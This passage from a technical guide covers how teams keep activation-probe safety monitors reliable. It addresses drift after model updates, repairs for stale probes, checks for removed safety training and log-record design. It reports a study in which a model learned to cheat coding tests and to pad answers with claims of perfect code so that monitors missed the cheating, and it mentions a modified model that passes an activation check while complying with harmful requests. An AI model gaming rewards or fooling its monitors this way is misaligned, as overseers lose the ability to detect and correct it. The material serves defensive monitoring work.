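The daily number of alarms is the easiest thing to log. A sudden jump deserves attention, but a steady count is almost no evidence that a probe still works. For example, the monitor described earlier flags 80 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones in every million. If it lost all ability to recognise harm and flagged 1% of exchanges at random, the count would fall from 10,079 to about 10,000. That drop of 79 is smaller than the ordinary variation of about 100 between one batch of a million exchanges and the next.

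A better test is to send a fixed set of texts, some known to be harmful and others known to be harmless, through the complete live system every day. Since the texts never change, any change in their scores beyond rounding must come from the model, the probe or the serving software. If their scores are stable but the scores of real traffic have changed, the traffic itself has changed, and the threshold may be wrong even though the probe works as before.

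The team should compare real scores separately for each product, language and length range, because a large change in a small group can disappear in the total. It should also add the misses that its audits find to the fixed set. Otherwise the set will only represent attacks known at launch.

People may also try to weaken a signal deliberately, which is another reason to keep testing it on known harmful cases.

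### How a model update makes a probe stale

A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. Developers often change the model after launch, for example by fine-tuning or quantising it. If the activations change, the probe can become less accurate unless developers update it.

Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 1.5. Harmful requests have the activation (2, 0) and harmless ones have (−2, 0), so they score 2 and −2. Fine-tuning then rotates both activations by 60 degrees, to (1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), which changes the scores to 1 and −1. The AUROC is still 1 because harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, but no harmful request crosses the threshold. The model separates the two kinds of request as well as before, and a new probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) would restore the original scores.

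*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this effect in two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained probes at six layers of the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and requests that call for a refusal, then tested the probes unchanged on updated versions of the models.

Some updates only quantised the model. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and called a probe unusable if its AUROC fell below 0.70.

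| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (SmoothQuant) | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, added weights kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, added weights merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
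| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning was clearly more damaging than quantisation. The percentages are less certain than you might expect from 2,520 results, because those results come from only two models and 12 updates, and many are for near-identical probes that Duan trained on overlapping parts of the same data.

The frequency of large drops also depended on the target. Across all updates, they affected 57% of the results for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for refusals. The figure for personal information may be high partly because some of the fine-tuning specifically taught the models to remove such information. However, training a model on a behaviour doesn't always degrade the matching probe, since fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable.

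For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, while the median detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by about 12 percentage points. The drop in detection rate is a rough estimate, because a 1% limit allows only one false alarm in a test set with about 150 harmless cases.

Probes that read the model's answers may be more fragile than those that read prompts. In a smaller comparison of 12 results, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on answers and 0.030 for probes on prompts.

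### Repairing a stale probe

In most cases, fine-tuning had moved the signal without destroying it. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, then finds the formula that best converts the new activations into the old ones, so that the old probe can be used on them. In the two-number example, the formula would rotate the activations back by 60 degrees.

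This repaired all 111 of the stale results that Duan tried it on. A result counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. That is a low standard, but the typical results were much better. For personal information, the repaired probes had AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Duan adds that no probe needed its scores recalibrated. That conclusion applies only to AUROC, so the team still has to check the alarm threshold on new harmless cases. The repair also requires the old model, which is another reason to keep old versions.

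### When to check again

Duan recommends retesting every probe after any fine-tuning and spot-checking probes after quantisation. A team with many probes can start with the ones most likely to fail. Duan's statistical model predicted which probes would degrade the most, using only information available before the update. It predicted better than simple averages for kinds of update it had not seen, but barely better for a new language model. Duan treats it as a way to prioritise testing, not as a substitute for it.

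*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a check on the model itself that takes 10 to 40 seconds. It compares the model's average activation for harmful requests with its average for similar harmless ones, such as a request to build a birdhouse. The difference between the two averages has a direction and a size, and the check compares both with a stored baseline. A model fails if the cosine similarity between the two directions is below 0.8, or if the size has changed by more than 20%.

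Quantising Llama 3.1 8B to four bits changed the distance by at most 4.4%. A version altered to stop it refusing failed clearly, with a similarity of 0.55 and a 41% change in distance. But another altered version of the same model, DarkIdol, kept the direction and distance almost intact while complying with nearly all of 20 harmful requests. A stable internal signal therefore doesn't show that the model still behaves safely. The distances are imprecise because each comes from only 16 pairs of requests.

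Changes outside the model also require new checks. A new product, a new language or much longer prompts can make the old threshold wrong, so the team needs new harmless cases from that traffic. New serving software can change where or how precisely the system reads an activation. If scores on the fixed set shift without a planned change, the team should find out why before relying on the alarms again.

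### Training a model against its own monitor

If a developer uses a good probe in training by rewarding the model for low scores, the model can earn the reward by behaving better or by misbehaving in a way that the probe scores as harmless. In the second case, the harm continues but the probe no longer detects it.

The post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from the research group Aether, describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B. The model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed a visible test. It could cheat by writing code that returned the expected answers. A penalty proportional to a monitor's suspicion score reduced the reward. If passing earns 1, the reward falls to 0.05 for a cheating program with a suspicion score of 0.95, but only to 0.55 for one with a score of 0.45, so training favours cheating with a lower suspicion score.

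The researchers penalised the model using one monitor at a time, either a probe or a language model that read the text, and measured the effect on the others. Training against a probe made the text monitors worse at telling cheating from honest work, and training against a weak text monitor made the probes worse. The strongest text monitor was hard to fool, and training against it improved most of the others.

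In one run, the model learned to fill its answers with claims that its code was perfect, which completely fooled the weak text monitors. A stronger one began rating honest programs as suspicious too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes ended up giving honest and cheating programs the same high scores.

The probes in this experiment read the original model's activations as it processed the new model's text, so their failures came from changes in what the new model wrote. A probe on the live model would also be affected by changes in that model's activations, so it could do worse. The experiment covered one model and one task, and many of the error bars are wide, so the particular pairings may not hold elsewhere.

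Sometimes the scores for cheating fell but stayed higher than those for honest work. A new threshold can fix the monitor in that case, but not when cheating and honest work get the same scores. To tell these situations apart, a team needs scores from before and after training for known examples of both.

The safest policy is to keep the scores of any signal used for monitoring out of the training reward. Milder uses of the scores, such as repeatedly choosing the model version that raises the fewest alarms, can have a similar effect to including them in the reward. The experiment also suggests that a second monitor kept out of training may not stay reliable, so the team should test it at several points during training.

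### An example log record

Some facts about a probe are the same for every exchange, so they belong in one record for each version of the probe. They include the probe's training data, the harmless cases used to set its threshold, its results on the fixed set, and whether anyone has used its scores to train or select a model.

The record below shows a single reading, with invented values, for the coding agent that might leak an access key. A record this size takes up less than a kilobyte, so a million would take up less than a gigabyte.

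| Field | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record, task and account | r-88213; task 4417; account code 7F2 | Groups the steps that one reviewer will check together, and links repeated attempts without storing a name |
| Time and product | 5 October 2026, 14:02; coding agent; English | Lets the team compare scores over time and between groups |
| Model | Version 4.1, 8-bit, with a code that identifies the exact weights | Makes it possible to recompute the activations and to trace a change in scores to an update |
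| Serving software | Version 2.8 | An upgrade can change the activations slightly or the point where the system reads them |
| Probe and aggregation rule | Leak probe 3.2; 16-token moving average | Scores from different versions are not comparable |
| Tokens covered | 1 to 8,212, in three pieces | Reveals whether the probe skipped any text; Goodfire attaches similar position data to saved activations |
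| Timing | Before the second network command | Shows whether the alarm came in time to prevent the upload |
| Score | 2.3, before the sigmoid | Allows the team to try other thresholds; the sigmoid squeezes high scores together |
| Highest-scoring passage | Tokens 8,020 to 8,035 | Shows the reviewer where to look first |
| Threshold | Alarm if the score is above 1.5 | Settles what happens at exactly 1.5; Gao corrected this detail late and could confirm from saved scores that no decision changed |
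| Further check | Text classifier 5.0; score 1.9 | Shows which stage was responsible for a mistake |
| Response | Held the command and asked the user | Lets the team measure what false alarms cost |
| Reason for review | Alarm; 100% chance of selection | An audited exchange needs its own figure here, such as 0.002%, to get the right weight in an estimate of misses |
| Verdict | Harmful; reviewer 12; rulebook 5 | Provides a label for training, and shows which labels to revisit if the rules change |
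| Text | Location in a separate encrypted store; delete on 4 November 2026 | Lets more people study the scores than may read the conversation |
| Activations | None | The team can recompute them from the tokens until the deletion date |
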